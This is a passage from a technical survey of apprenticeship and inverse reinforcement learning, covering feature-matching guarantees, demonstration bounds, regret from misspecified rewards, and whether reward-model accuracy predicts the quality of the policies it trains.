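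In the two-lane example, suppose the first policy always keeps to the right lane, with feature expectations (10, 0). The expert beats it by the widest margin, 5.7, under a reward that favours the middle lane and penalises the right. The best policy for that reward always keeps to the middle lane, with feature expectations (0, 10). No reward now makes the expert better than both policies, so the search stops. Keeping to the right lane on 60 per cent of trips and the middle lane on the rest matches the expert's feature expectations of (6, 4).

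The final weights are either zero or equal for the two lanes, so we can learn nothing from them about what the expert wants. The learner also never changes lanes, whereas the expert may do so several times a trip to overtake. This difference doesn't affect the return if her reward depends only on lanes, but if she cares about overtaking, the designer should have listed it as a feature.

The number of rounds before the search stops is at most of the order

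k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log( k/((1−γ)ε) ).

In the proof, each round multiplies the distance between the expert and the best mixture by at most √(k/(k + (1−γ)²ε²)). With k = 64 features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this guarantees that the algorithm stops within about 8.6 million rounds, though Abbeel and Ng ran only 30 in their driving experiment.

### How many demonstrations it takes

So far the learner has known μ_E exactly. In practice it averages the feature totals over m recorded trajectories, and Abbeel and Ng prove that its loss is at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

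m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ).

With 64 features, a discount factor of 0.99, an acceptable loss of 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the first factor is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 7.85, which gives about ten million trajectories. The largest possible return at this discount factor is 100, so that many trajectories guarantee, with 95 per cent probability, a loss of at most one per cent of the largest possible return.

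Abbeel and Ng's gridworld experiment had the same number of features and the same discount factor. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 blocks, with one feature per block, and gave roughly a tenth of the blocks a positive reward. Moves failed 30 per cent of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. The learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few trajectories, far fewer than three simpler methods needed. One of those copied the expert's action wherever it had seen her act and moved at random elsewhere. Even the largest sample they tried, 100,000 trajectories, was a hundredth of what the theorem asks for. (The score was that of the best policy on the list, so it assumes that someone can recognise the best one.)

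The gap is less surprising because the theorem gives a sufficient number of trajectories, not a necessary one. Its proof allows for each feature total to vary between 0 and 100 across trajectories, and for all 64 estimates to be inaccurate at once. Three years later, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire) removed the factor k by requiring only that each feature's estimate be accurate. Its bound gives about 1.4 million trajectories for the same figures, still far more than the gridworld needed.

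### Five ways to drive

In the second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car moved at a fixed 56 miles per hour, faster than the rest of the traffic, and could use any of three lanes or leave the road on either side. Fifteen features described its lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers picked a policy by inspection.

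| Style | Time in collision: shown / learned | Time in right lane: shown / learned | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% / 0% | 60% / 60% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 12% / 13% | 47% / 58% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% / 0% | 71% / 74% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, return to hit cars | 6% / 6% | 29% / 27% | +0.108 |
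| Middle lane, ignore other cars | 6% / 5% | 0% / 0% | +0.009 |

The learner reproduced each style recognisably, and the signs of the weights mostly make sense, but other details of the learned rewards are wrong. In the first style, the driver preferred the middle lane to the left, but the two have nearly identical weights (0.0078 and 0.0077). In the last style, the right lane has a much lower weight than the left, although the driver simply stayed in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng expected this because their guarantee depends on matched feature expectations, "not on recovering the true underlying reward function".

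The learner did not always match the expert closely. The expert who hit cars spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane and the learner spent 32 per cent, which would be a real loss if time in that lane were valued. The experiment had no true reward, so Abbeel and Ng could not report how much the learner lost from this difference.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The features have to express the true reward, at least approximately. Suppose the true reward is w·φ(s) plus a residual that no weighting of the features can express, and that the residual's magnitude is at most e. Over a whole run, the residual adds up to at most e/(1−γ) for the expert and the same for the learner, so the learner may lose up to 2e/(1−γ) on top of ε. Abbeel and Ng call this a graceful degradation, since the added loss is proportional to the largest residual. But the multiplier is 200 at γ = 0.99, so an error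 of 0.01 per step can add 2 to the loss, and omitting a feature that matters makes the residual large. A designer can add features, and having one for every action in every state would express any reward. The learner would then have to match the expert in every detail, and the sample bound would grow accordingly.

The environment also has to stay the same, because feature expectations depend on the environment as well as the policy. In the example of the driver with two roads, with one feature for each stretch of the trip and jams on one day in five, her totals are 1 for reaching the motorway, 0.72 for finishing on a clear motorway and 0.18 for leaving a jam. During the roadworks, no policy can achieve the 0.72. A learner that still matches the old totals as closely as it can takes the motorway on 96 per cent of mornings. It also stays in 37 per cent of the jams, because leaving them all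 would raise the total for leaving a jam far above 0.18. Its regret is 3.7, about three times the 1.2 that comes from repeating her old policy.

Finally, the guarantee is relative to the expert, whose own regret can be large. The inequality holds in both directions, so, as Syed and Schapire point out, the learner will do almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". If the driver sits out every jam, at a regret of 1.8, a learner that matches her also has a regret of about 1.8.

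### Beating the expert

Syed and Schapire's remedy is to add knowledge about the features. Suppose the designer knows each feature's sign, so that more of it is never worse, other things being equal. The weights are then non-negative, and they add up to 1. The learner chooses a policy, an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst next to the expert, and the learner's best guaranteed advantage is

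v⋆ = max over π of min over w of [ w·μ(π) − w·μ_E ],

where π may be a random mixture of policies.

This advantage is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the result is the same if the opponent chooses w first, and for any fixed w the learner's best policy does at least as well as the expert. The advantage is positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature. The algorithm puts a weight on each feature, plans for the resulting reward, shifts weight towards the features on which the learner does worse than the expert, and repeats. The number of rounds it needs grows with log k rather than k log k.

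They tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions, causing 1.1 per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced that rate, while the new method's policy drove just as fast but caused only 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. From this expert, the new method produced a policy with medium speed and no collisions.

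With no expert to watch, the method again drove at medium speed without collisions. So the improvement over the destructive driver apparently came from the designer's signs and not from the demonstrations. It is also an improvement only by the designer's standard, because that driver wanted to hit cars. If the designer is unsure of a sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v⋆ to zero, and the learner returns to matching the expert. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same game as a general form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learned policy is again guaranteed to do no worse than the expert and may do better.

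### Imitation as a game against the worst reward

Later imitation methods keep the game and change the set of rewards 𝓡 from which the opponent chooses:

min over π of max over r in 𝓡 of [ J(π_E; r) − J(π; r) ]

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) relates the earlier methods by the set of rewards the opponent may choose from. If the rewards are linear in the features, with a weight vector of length at most 1, the inner maximum is the distance between the expert's and the learner's feature expectations, which is what Abbeel and Ng minimise. If the weights are instead non-negative and add up to 1, it is the learner's largest shortfall on any single feature. If the opponent may choose any function of state and action, the learner has to match the expert's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which she takes each action in each state.

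A larger class protects the learner against more rewards but makes the expert harder to match. With finite data, a learner that matched the recorded frequencies exactly would never enter a state that the expert happened not to visit. Ho and Ermon therefore penalise differences smoothly, using a second neural network trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. At the extreme, the opponent may assign any reward between 0 and 1 to each whole trajectory. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) that the worst loss is then the total variation distance between the two distributions of trajectories, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. To be safe against every such reward, the learner must therefore copy the expert's behaviour as a whole.

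It also matters whether the learner can try out its policy. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) compares learners that match rewards on their own trajectories with learners that see only the expert's. If the average error per step in the training game is ε and a task has T steps, the first kind loses at most 2εT, while the second can lose on the order of εT². One wrong action may take the second kind somewhere the expert never went, and it may then go wrong at every remaining step. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a given ε is harder to achieve in the first game. But Swamy and colleagues construct a task where the second kind's loss does grow with εT², so a better algorithm cannot remove the square.

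Matching an expert takes fewer demonstrations than early bounds suggested. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies linear rewards with an entropy bonus and measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's. With n demonstrations, the error from limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n in earlier results. However, the loss of reward can be as large as the square root of the divergence, so halving this bound on the loss still takes about four times as many demonstrations. If the true reward belongs to the chosen class, the game between the learner and an adversary that picks rewards from that class bounds the loss directly, and the learner does not have to match the full distribution of trajectories.

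### When the learner cannot do what the expert does

Exact matching may be impossible even with unlimited data. A robot has different joints from a person, and a self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to. Trying to match the expert as closely as possible can then lead to poor performance. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot learn to do so. Because collecting stars distinguishes the human from the learner, a learner that tries to collect them may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as many as the human.

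Suppose the expert averages 10 points and 4 stars, and the learner can manage either 10 points and no stars or 8 points and 3 stars. The second option is closer to the expert's averages, but if only points matter, it is 2 points worse. The article suggests that the human stop collecting stars and demonstrate a way of playing that the learner can copy.

Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, keep the demonstrations and change the target. They compare the learner with the best policy available to it, meaning the one with the smallest loss against the worst reward in the class. If the learner knows the environment's dynamics and has N recorded steps from the expert, their first algorithm, STILE, loses at most

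3/(1−γ) × min over π of ‖d^π − d^E‖₁

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Here d^π and d^E are the frequencies with which the learner and the expert visit each state and action, and the minimum is over the policies that the learner can carry out. More data removes the second term but not the first.

STILE has to compare every pair of policies, which is infeasible for neural networks. There is no general shortcut either. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a theorem by Jia and colleagues that in some environments with H steps, any algorithm needs on the order of 2^H queries (about 10¹⁵ for 50 steps) to find a good policy, even if it can query the expert's value for any action.

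Rohatgi and colleagues found a similar divide for learners that only see recordings. They used the squared Hellinger distance, another way of comparing distributions of trajectories. By this measure, an ideal statistical method comes within a constant factor of the best available policy. Behavioural cloning and any other method that fits one step at a time can be worse by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of steps. They also proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can do much better in general for a simple class of sequence models. These results also apply to next-token prediction, the usual way of training language models, because it is a form of behavioural cloning.

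Efficient guarantees therefore need extra structure, which can come from the environment. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) assumes that the value function of every policy is linear in known features. An algorithm can then come arbitrarily close to the expert's performance from recordings alone, without assuming that her policy belongs to a class the learner knows.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues instead make an assumption about the learner's policies. They ask how much larger an improvement would be possible, on average over the states that the expert visits, if the learner could take any action and not only those its policies allow. The largest such gap, over all current policies and all rewards in the class, is ε_Π. With unlimited demonstrations, the loss of their second algorithm, GUITAR, is at most

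Hε_Π + H²ε + H√(ln|𝓡|/n),

where ε is the error in planning, |𝓡| the number of rewards in the class and n the number of rounds. More computation reduces the last two terms. The first is the price of the learner's limitations, and it grows with H rather than H². Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1 per step, so no policy can lose more than H, and the bound is informative only if ε_Π is well below 1.

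GUITAR saves effort by starting practice runs from useful states instead of always from the beginning. Earlier methods used states from the expert's demonstrations, but a learner gains little from practising in states it cannot reach. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested GUITAR on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with a barrier across the expert's route. With GUITAR, the robot practised from states visited by a policy within its abilities, and no other interactive method solved the maze. In a second test, the learner's limbs and joint ranges differed from the expert's, and the same approach sped up learning. The extra states came from the best policy the learner could carry out, which would rarely be available in practice, although the researchers also tested a worse one.

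Their condition does not account for whether the learner can recover from a mistake. In a task like walking along a cliff edge, no policy can undo a fall, so a learner that is slightly more likely to slip than the expert may do better to take another path.

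## How much is lost by acting on a slightly wrong reward?

An agent that matches an expert can act well only in situations she has visited and, without extra knowledge, only as well as she does. To do better than her or act in new situations, it has to plan with the inferred reward, including any errors in it. Its regret is small if those errors are small everywhere, but if they are small only on average over the expert's behaviour, the agent can lose all the reward it could have earned.

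### When the error is small everywhere

Let R be the true reward and R̂ the inferred one, and suppose they differ by at most ε at every step the agent could take. Over a whole run, the discounted errors add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ), so no policy's return changes by more than that. Now let π⋆ be the best policy for R and π̂ the best policy for R̂. The regret of π̂ splits into three parts:

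J(π⋆; R) − J(π̂; R) = [J(π⋆; R) − J(π⋆; R̂)] + [J(π⋆; R̂) − J(π̂; R̂)] + [J(π̂; R̂) − J(π̂; R)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy for R̂. Each of the other two compares the same policy under two rewards, so it is at most ε/(1−γ). The regret is therefore at most

2ε/(1−γ).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, returns lie between 0 and 100, and an error of 0.01 per step lowers the return by at most 2. At γ = 0.9 the same error lowers it by at most 0.2 out of 10, which is also 2 per cent. A longer horizon raises the possible loss only in proportion to the possible return. If the planner gets only within ε′ of the best return under R̂, its regret can be larger by up to ε′.

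No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose the agent chooses once between two places that give rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 at every later step, and the inferred reward is 0.50 for both. The planner may pick the worse place and lose 0.02 per step, or almost 2 in total.

The loss is this large only if the errors make the better option look worse and the worse one look better. A reward that is too high by 0.01 everywhere causes no loss, and neither does potential shaping, which can change rewards by thousands. The bound is therefore most informative after removing such harmless differences, which the distance measures EPIC and STARC are designed to do.

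### The same error in a value function

Some agents store approximate values instead of rewards. They look one step ahead, add the immediate reward to the discounted approximate value of the next state, and take the action with the highest sum. Satinder Singh and Richard Yee proved in 1994 that if the approximate values are within ε of the optimal ones in every state, the regret is at most

2γε/(1−γ).

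This bound has almost the same form as the bound for rewards, but here ε is the error in total reward rather than in the reward for a single step. With γ = 0.99 and values between 0 and 100, an error of 1 gives a bound of 198, which is uninformative because the agent cannot lose more than 100.

The bound is so large because the agent can repeat the same mistake. At each step, errors in the values can make it choose an action that is worse by up to 2γε, and this can happen again at every later step. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent is one move away from a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, while moving there and waiting both give 0. The true values are 100 for the rewarding state and 99 for the agent's current state. If the approximate values are 99.4 and 99.6 respectively, each is within 0.6 of the truth, but waiting looks better than moving. The agent waits, faces the same comparison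 again, and so waits forever. It receives no reward, so its regret is 99.

A planner with a slightly wrong reward does not make this mistake, because it computes its values from the reward. If its rewards are within 0.01 of the true ones, it values waiting forever at most at 1 and moving at least at 98. A reward error of 0.01 per step can shift a state's value by as much as 1, so it is comparable in size to the other agent's value error. But the planner loses at most 2, while the agent with the wrong values may lose nearly everything. Inferring a reward therefore has a further advantage over inferring a value function, provided that the agent can plan well.

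### When approximation costs nothing

The action gap in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. If the agent's estimate of every action's value is within ε of the truth, it can underestimate the best action by at most ε and overestimate any other by at most ε. So if the gap is more than 2ε, the best action still has the highest estimate, and the agent loses nothing. If instead the reward is off by up to ε per step, estimated values can be off by ε/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the gap must be more than 2ε/(1−γ) to guarantee this.

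In the example of the driver with two roads, the gap in value between her options is 4.2 at home and 10 in a jam. Her trip has at most two stretches, so few errors can add up. If each of her five rewards is within e of the truth, the estimated value of the motorway is off by at most e + 0.9e = 1.9e, and that of the side streets by at most e. At home, the planner picks the right road as long as 2.9e is less than 4.2, so errors of up to 1.4 minutes in each reward don't change its choice. During the roadworks the gap is only 1.2, and the tolerance falls to 0.4 minutes. Whether an inferred reward is accurate enough therefore depends on the environment.

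When the gap is narrow, mistakes are easier to make but lose less reward. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) describes a person who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad vegetable soup at −1. A learner that swaps the first two numbers chooses the cake and loses 0.01. Small losses can still add up if the agent keeps making mistakes. For the agent that waits forever, the gap is only 0.99, but it loses that amount at every step.

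### When the error is small only on average

These results require the reward error to be small wherever the agent might go, but a learner can check its reward only against the behaviour it has seen. Suppose it sees the person above take the muffin every time. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup then fits her behaviour as well as the earlier one that swapped muffin and cake, because her choice falls 0.01 short of the best under both. But an agent that plans with the new reward serves soup, at a regret of 2.

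An inferred reward with a small average error over a long record of behaviour can still lead to a large loss. Suppose an expert spends 99.9 per cent of her time in a usual state, which is worth 0.5 per step, and 0.1 per cent in a rare state, which is worth 0. The inferred reward is correct for the usual state but assigns 1 to the rare one, so its average error over the expert's time is 0.001. If the bound for rewards applied to this average error, the regret would be at most 0.2 with γ = 0.99. But an agent that can settle in either state moves to the rare one and stays there, expecting a return of 100 and getting 0. Staying in the usual state would have returned 50.

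The average fails as a guide because it weights each error by how often the expert meets it, whereas the loss depends on how often the agent meets it. The argument with the three brackets gives

regret ≤ (1/(1−γ)) × (average error under π⋆ + average error under π̂),

where each average is over the discounted time that the policy spends in each state. The average under π̂ can exceed the average under the expert by a factor of C, the largest ratio between the agent's share of time in any state and hers. In the example C is 1,000, which turns an average error of 0.001 into an error of 1. Such a large factor is not just bad luck. Planning leads the agent to wherever the inferred reward is highest, and those places include the ones where it is too high.

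More demonstrations from the same expert help only slowly. If we treat the steps as independent, she has a 61 per cent chance of never entering the rare state in 500 recorded steps. Even when she does enter it, a learner that minimises the average error barely reduces that error by correcting its mistake there. Skilled experts make this worse because they avoid bad states and so leave the least data about what an agent should avoid.

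The failure can occur even when a reward function is trained directly on the true rewards of an expert's steps, rather than inferred from behaviour. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives an example from a small gridworld. The learned reward closely matched the true one on such steps, but a map of which parts of the image affected its output suggested that it had learned a different rule. In a changed version of the environment, an agent following that rule would go to an object that destroys the goal and earn a true return of zero.

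### Conditions that restore a guarantee

One remedy is to require accuracy for every policy and not only for the expert's. In an appendix, Lazzati and colleagues discuss the distance

d_all(R, R̂) = max over π of | J(π; R) − J(π; R̂) |.

If the distance between the true and inferred rewards is at most ε, no policy's return differs by more than ε between them, so a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward has a regret of at most 2ε under the true one. In the rare-state example, the policy of staying in the rare state has a return of 0 under one reward and 100 under the other. The distance is therefore 100, and the guarantee rightly does not apply for any smaller ε.

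Accuracy along a single good policy is enough if the inferred reward never overestimates. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, prove this for tasks of fixed length, under two conditions:

- Some policy π has a regret of at most ε̄ under the true reward, and the inferred reward values it accurately. At every step, the remaining value of π under R and under R̂ differs by at most ε, on average over the states that π reaches.
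- For every action in every state at every step, R̂ is no higher than R.

Under the accuracy condition, any policy whose return under R̂ is within ε′ of the best has a true regret of at most ε + ε′ + 2ε̄. The condition applies to values rather than individual rewards, so reward errors that cancel when summed do not increase this bound.

The proof is a chain of inequalities. If π̂ is the policy that the planner finds, then

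J(π̂; R) ≥ J(π̂; R̂) ≥ J(π; R̂) − ε′ ≥ J(π; R) − ε − ε′ ≥ J(π⋆; R) − ε̄ − ε − ε′.

The first step holds because R̂ never overestimates, the second because π̂ is nearly the best policy for R̂, the third because R̂ values π accurately, and the last because π is nearly optimal. (The chain uses ε̄ only once, so the published bound is slightly loose.)

The rare-state example meets the accuracy condition, since the expert's regret is only 0.05 and the inferred reward overstates her return by only 0.1. However, the inferred reward violates the ban on overestimates. If it had put the rare state at −1 instead of 1, the average error would have been the same, but the agent would have stayed in the usual state and lost nothing.

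To avoid overestimates, Zhao and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward of each action in each state. The penalty is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the data contain that action in that state, so it is largest where there is least evidence. This approach, called pessimism, comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from fixed recordings and cannot try things out. The data need to cover only one good policy. To measure coverage, Zhao and colleagues divide how often that policy takes each action in each state by how often the recorded policy does. The number of recordings they need grows in proportion to the average of this ratio. If the recordings are the expert's own and the good policy is hers, coverage is perfect.

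The drawback of pessimism is that it also makes the learner pass up real opportunities. If the recordings cover only a mediocre expert, then ε̄ is her regret, and the guarantee is only relative to her performance, as in imitation learning.

A penalty for scarce data does not resolve ambiguity, which is the larger difficulty. Lazzati and colleagues prove that even a learner that knows the environment and the expert's policy exactly cannot be sure of finding a reward with a small d_all distance to the true one, because the feasible set always contains others at some fixed distance from it. This is compatible with the accuracy guarantee for Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, which covers each candidate in the feasible set separately. Given any value function and any amounts by which unused actions fall short, the algorithm accurately estimates the reward they imply. It does not identify the true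 value function and amounts, so, as Lazzati and colleagues point out, one would in effect have to know these already to get a reward that is safe to plan with.

A learner can still produce a reward that is wrong but safe, provided that every nearly optimal policy for that reward behaves almost exactly like the expert. For the person with the muffin, one such reward is 1 for the muffin and −1 for everything else. It is badly wrong about the cake, but an agent that plans with it takes the muffin and loses nothing. As Lazzati and colleagues note, the max-margin algorithm of Abbeel and Ng uses rewards in this way. When the muffins have sold out, an agent can't use such a reward to choose among the other options, because they all get −1.

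### Features left out of the reward

When features are left out of the reward, a planner loses at most 2e/(1−γ), the same limit as for a learner that matches feature totals, but only if the omitted part never exceeds e in any state the planner can reach. If the omitted part can keep growing as the agent optimises, there may be no such limit.

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied an agent whose utility function covers only some of the attributes that a person cares about. According to the summary of this work by McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, the state that maximises the incomplete function can have arbitrarily low true utility. The result holds when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit and requires giving up more of the others.

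For example, a household robot might divide 10 units of effort between cooking (a) and cleaning (b). The true utility is ln a + ln b, so each further unit of effort on either task adds less than the one before. The inferred reward has no feature for cleaning, so it is ln a.

| Cooking | Cleaning | Inferred reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
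| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

If the robot starts with too little cooking, following the incomplete inferred reward at first raises the true utility, so a test that stopped at the table's second row would have shown only improvement. Past the halfway point, the true utility falls. In the table's last step, the inferred reward rises by 0.1 while the true utility drops by 4.5. As cleaning approaches zero, the true utility falls without limit.

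Demonstrations can easily hide such an omission. An expert who cares about both attributes may hold the cleaning level near 5 every day, so it hardly varies in the recordings and a learner has no evidence that it matters.

### Learned rewards that fail when reused

Researchers often judge a learned reward by how well an agent trained alongside it performs. That agent may do well even if the reward is badly wrong about states the agent never visits. A more demanding test is to freeze the reward and use it to train a new agent from scratch, as Ibarz and colleagues did for Atari games. McKinney and colleagues examined this test more closely in a small study first presented in 2022.

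McKinney and colleagues tested a learner that inferred rewards from comparisons. An agent practised, a simulated judge chose the better of two clips of its behaviour, the learner adjusted the reward to fit the judge's choices, and the agent practised again. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the agent practised between rounds of questions but kept the number of questions constant. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. Longer practice between rounds improved the original agent, but new agents trained on the resulting rewards performed worse. The researchers suggest that a well-practised agent supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward gives little guidance on the clumsy movements a beginner starts with.

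The cause was easier to see in a simpler environment with two rooms joined by a doorway, where only time in the inner room earned reward. The original agents rarely left that room, so the data hardly constrained the reward outside it. Some learned rewards were higher at places outside the room than anywhere inside, as in the rare-state example. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the learner instead averaged five separately trained rewards, every new agent did at least as well as its original, because the five networks had different false peaks and averaging lowered them.

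These are simple tasks with artificial judges, and the effect of longer practice did not appear in the gridworlds. Still, the study shows that an agent's good performance is weak evidence about the reward it trained on.

### Does a reward model's accuracy predict the policy it trains?

Most recent evidence on planning with learned rewards comes from language models. Developers train a network, called a reward model, to score responses to a prompt, usually using people's choices between pairs of responses. They then use reinforcement learning to make a language model produce responses with higher scores. The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Because accuracy is an average over a fixed set of responses, it should be most useful when a system only selects among existing responses, and less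 useful when training changes the responses.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this pattern. The researchers first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model. A reward model's accuracy on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its picks. They then trained a language model with 17 of the reward models. The benchmark identified the poor ones, but those scoring between about 50 and 68 all led to similar results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped little because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained. The paper concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

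Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a language model is likely to produce. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. In an experiment, they took a reward that stood for the truth and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. The squeezed reward was perfectly accurate, but it improved the language model more slowly than learned reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the language model's own responses correctly. Unlike in the earlier failures, the squeezed reward points the agent in the right direction, but the agent makes little progress. With longer training, the less accurate reward models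 led to an earlier plateau and sometimes a decline in true reward.

A more accurate reward model can also train a worse policy without any such manipulation. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained the same language model to answer science questions with several judges, which checked each answer against a list of criteria. Most of the judges were probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the reference for both columns below. The language model scored 0.232 before training.

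| Judge | Agreement with reference (macro-F1) | Score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The policy trained with the most accurate judge performed worst, and the one trained with the least accurate judge performed second best. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many answers nearly the same extreme score, which left the policy little to learn from. This agrees with the theory of Razin and colleagues, but it is one experiment with one policy. The researchers also fitted the probe they used for training separately, on a smaller sample.

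Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) made the broadest of these comparisons in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, training four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4, and negative in some settings. A version of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to affect training usually predicted the gain better, but its correlations were also below 0.4. As in the study by Razin and colleagues, the "true" reward came from another reward model, so these figures describe agreement with that model rather than with people.

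Shang and colleagues explain the weak correlation by the way training works. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind, shift probability between responses in small steps, and a response has little influence while its probability is low. An overrated response may therefore do no harm if the language model almost never produces it. For a simplified model of training, they prove that such errors change the final policy by at most ε (in total variation distance) if the initial probability of the affected responses is at most

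2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest error, B the largest length of the vectors that describe the responses, and T the training time.

This qualifies the rare-state example, which assumed an agent that optimises fully. A short training run may end before the policy finds the overrated state. But with Δ, B and T all equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.01, the condition requires an initial probability below about one in a million, so a state that the agent visits 0.1 per cent of the time is far too common. The allowed probability also falls exponentially as training continues.

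Some errors in the reward even help. If a language model often gives mediocre responses and very rarely excellent ones, training on the true reward can first make it give mediocre responses almost every time and then stall there. A reward that undervalues the mediocre responses avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues observed this when they trained a language model to satisfy two constraints, one much easier than the other. The model sometimes learned only the easy constraint when each earned half the reward, but it could learn both when it was rewarded only for satisfying both. When the constraints were about equally easy at the start, both schemes tended to work.

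Other researchers report better predictors than plain accuracy. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons, and counts a verdict as correct only if the reasons are also sound. On one benchmark, this stricter score had a correlation of 0.947 with the quality of the trained policies, while plain accuracy was a weak predictor. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models capture individual users' preferences, reports a higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks. But a score that ignores the starting policy cannot be reliable in general, because the same reward model can train one language model quickly and another arbitrarily slowly, as Razin and colleagues proved.

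## What standards are used to judge an inferred reward?

Accuracy on comparisons is only one standard for judging an inferred reward, and the others also have gaps. The crudest compares two lists of numbers. The strictest limits the loss from every choice between policies that an agent could make based on the inferred reward. Most of them require the true reward, which an evaluator normally has only in a benchmark.

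### Distance between the numbers

Skalse and colleagues point out that the Euclidean distance between two rewards, the square root of the summed squared differences at every step, doesn't reliably show how similarly they rank policies. Multiplying all five of the driver's rewards by 100 puts them 4,229 away from the originals but doesn't change her choices. If one copy of her rewards is multiplied by 0.001 and another by −0.001, the copies are only 0.09 apart, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

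This doesn't contradict the bound of 2ε/(1−γ) on the loss from errors of at most ε per step. The rewards in the first copy are so small that the driver can lose at most 0.0042, so a guarantee of a small loss is easy to satisfy and useless. The size of an error means little unless we also know how much could be lost. Hong and colleagues nevertheless used Euclidean distance in 2022 to study how wrong models of people affect reward inference. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) criticises that choice for this reason.

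### Matching actions and matching value

An evaluator who has only recordings can count how often the learned policy takes the expert's action. This doesn't require the true reward, but it gives every disagreement the same weight. Suppose the driver always makes the best choice, and a learned policy copies her except that it waits out every jam. With jams on one day in five, she makes 1.2 decisions per morning on average. The policy agrees with 1 of them, or 83 per cent, and its regret is 1.8. During the roadworks, she takes the side streets, so a policy that takes the motorway every morning never agrees with her, but its regret is only 1.2.

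Agreement also treats the expert's mistakes as correct answers, and it cannot separate rewards that predict the same behaviour.

If the true reward is available, the evaluator can measure what the disagreements cost. The inverse learning error is the difference in true value between the expert's policy and the policy that is optimal for the learned reward:

| J(π_E; R) − J(π̂; R) |.

One standard is the absolute difference between the values of the expert's policy and the learned policy under the true reward. Some versions compare the two value functions state by state. If the expert leaves traffic jams and the learned policy stays in them, the error is 1.8. This error equals regret only if the expert is optimal. If the expert stays in jams and the learned policy leaves them, the error is still 1.8, although the learned policy is better than the expert's.

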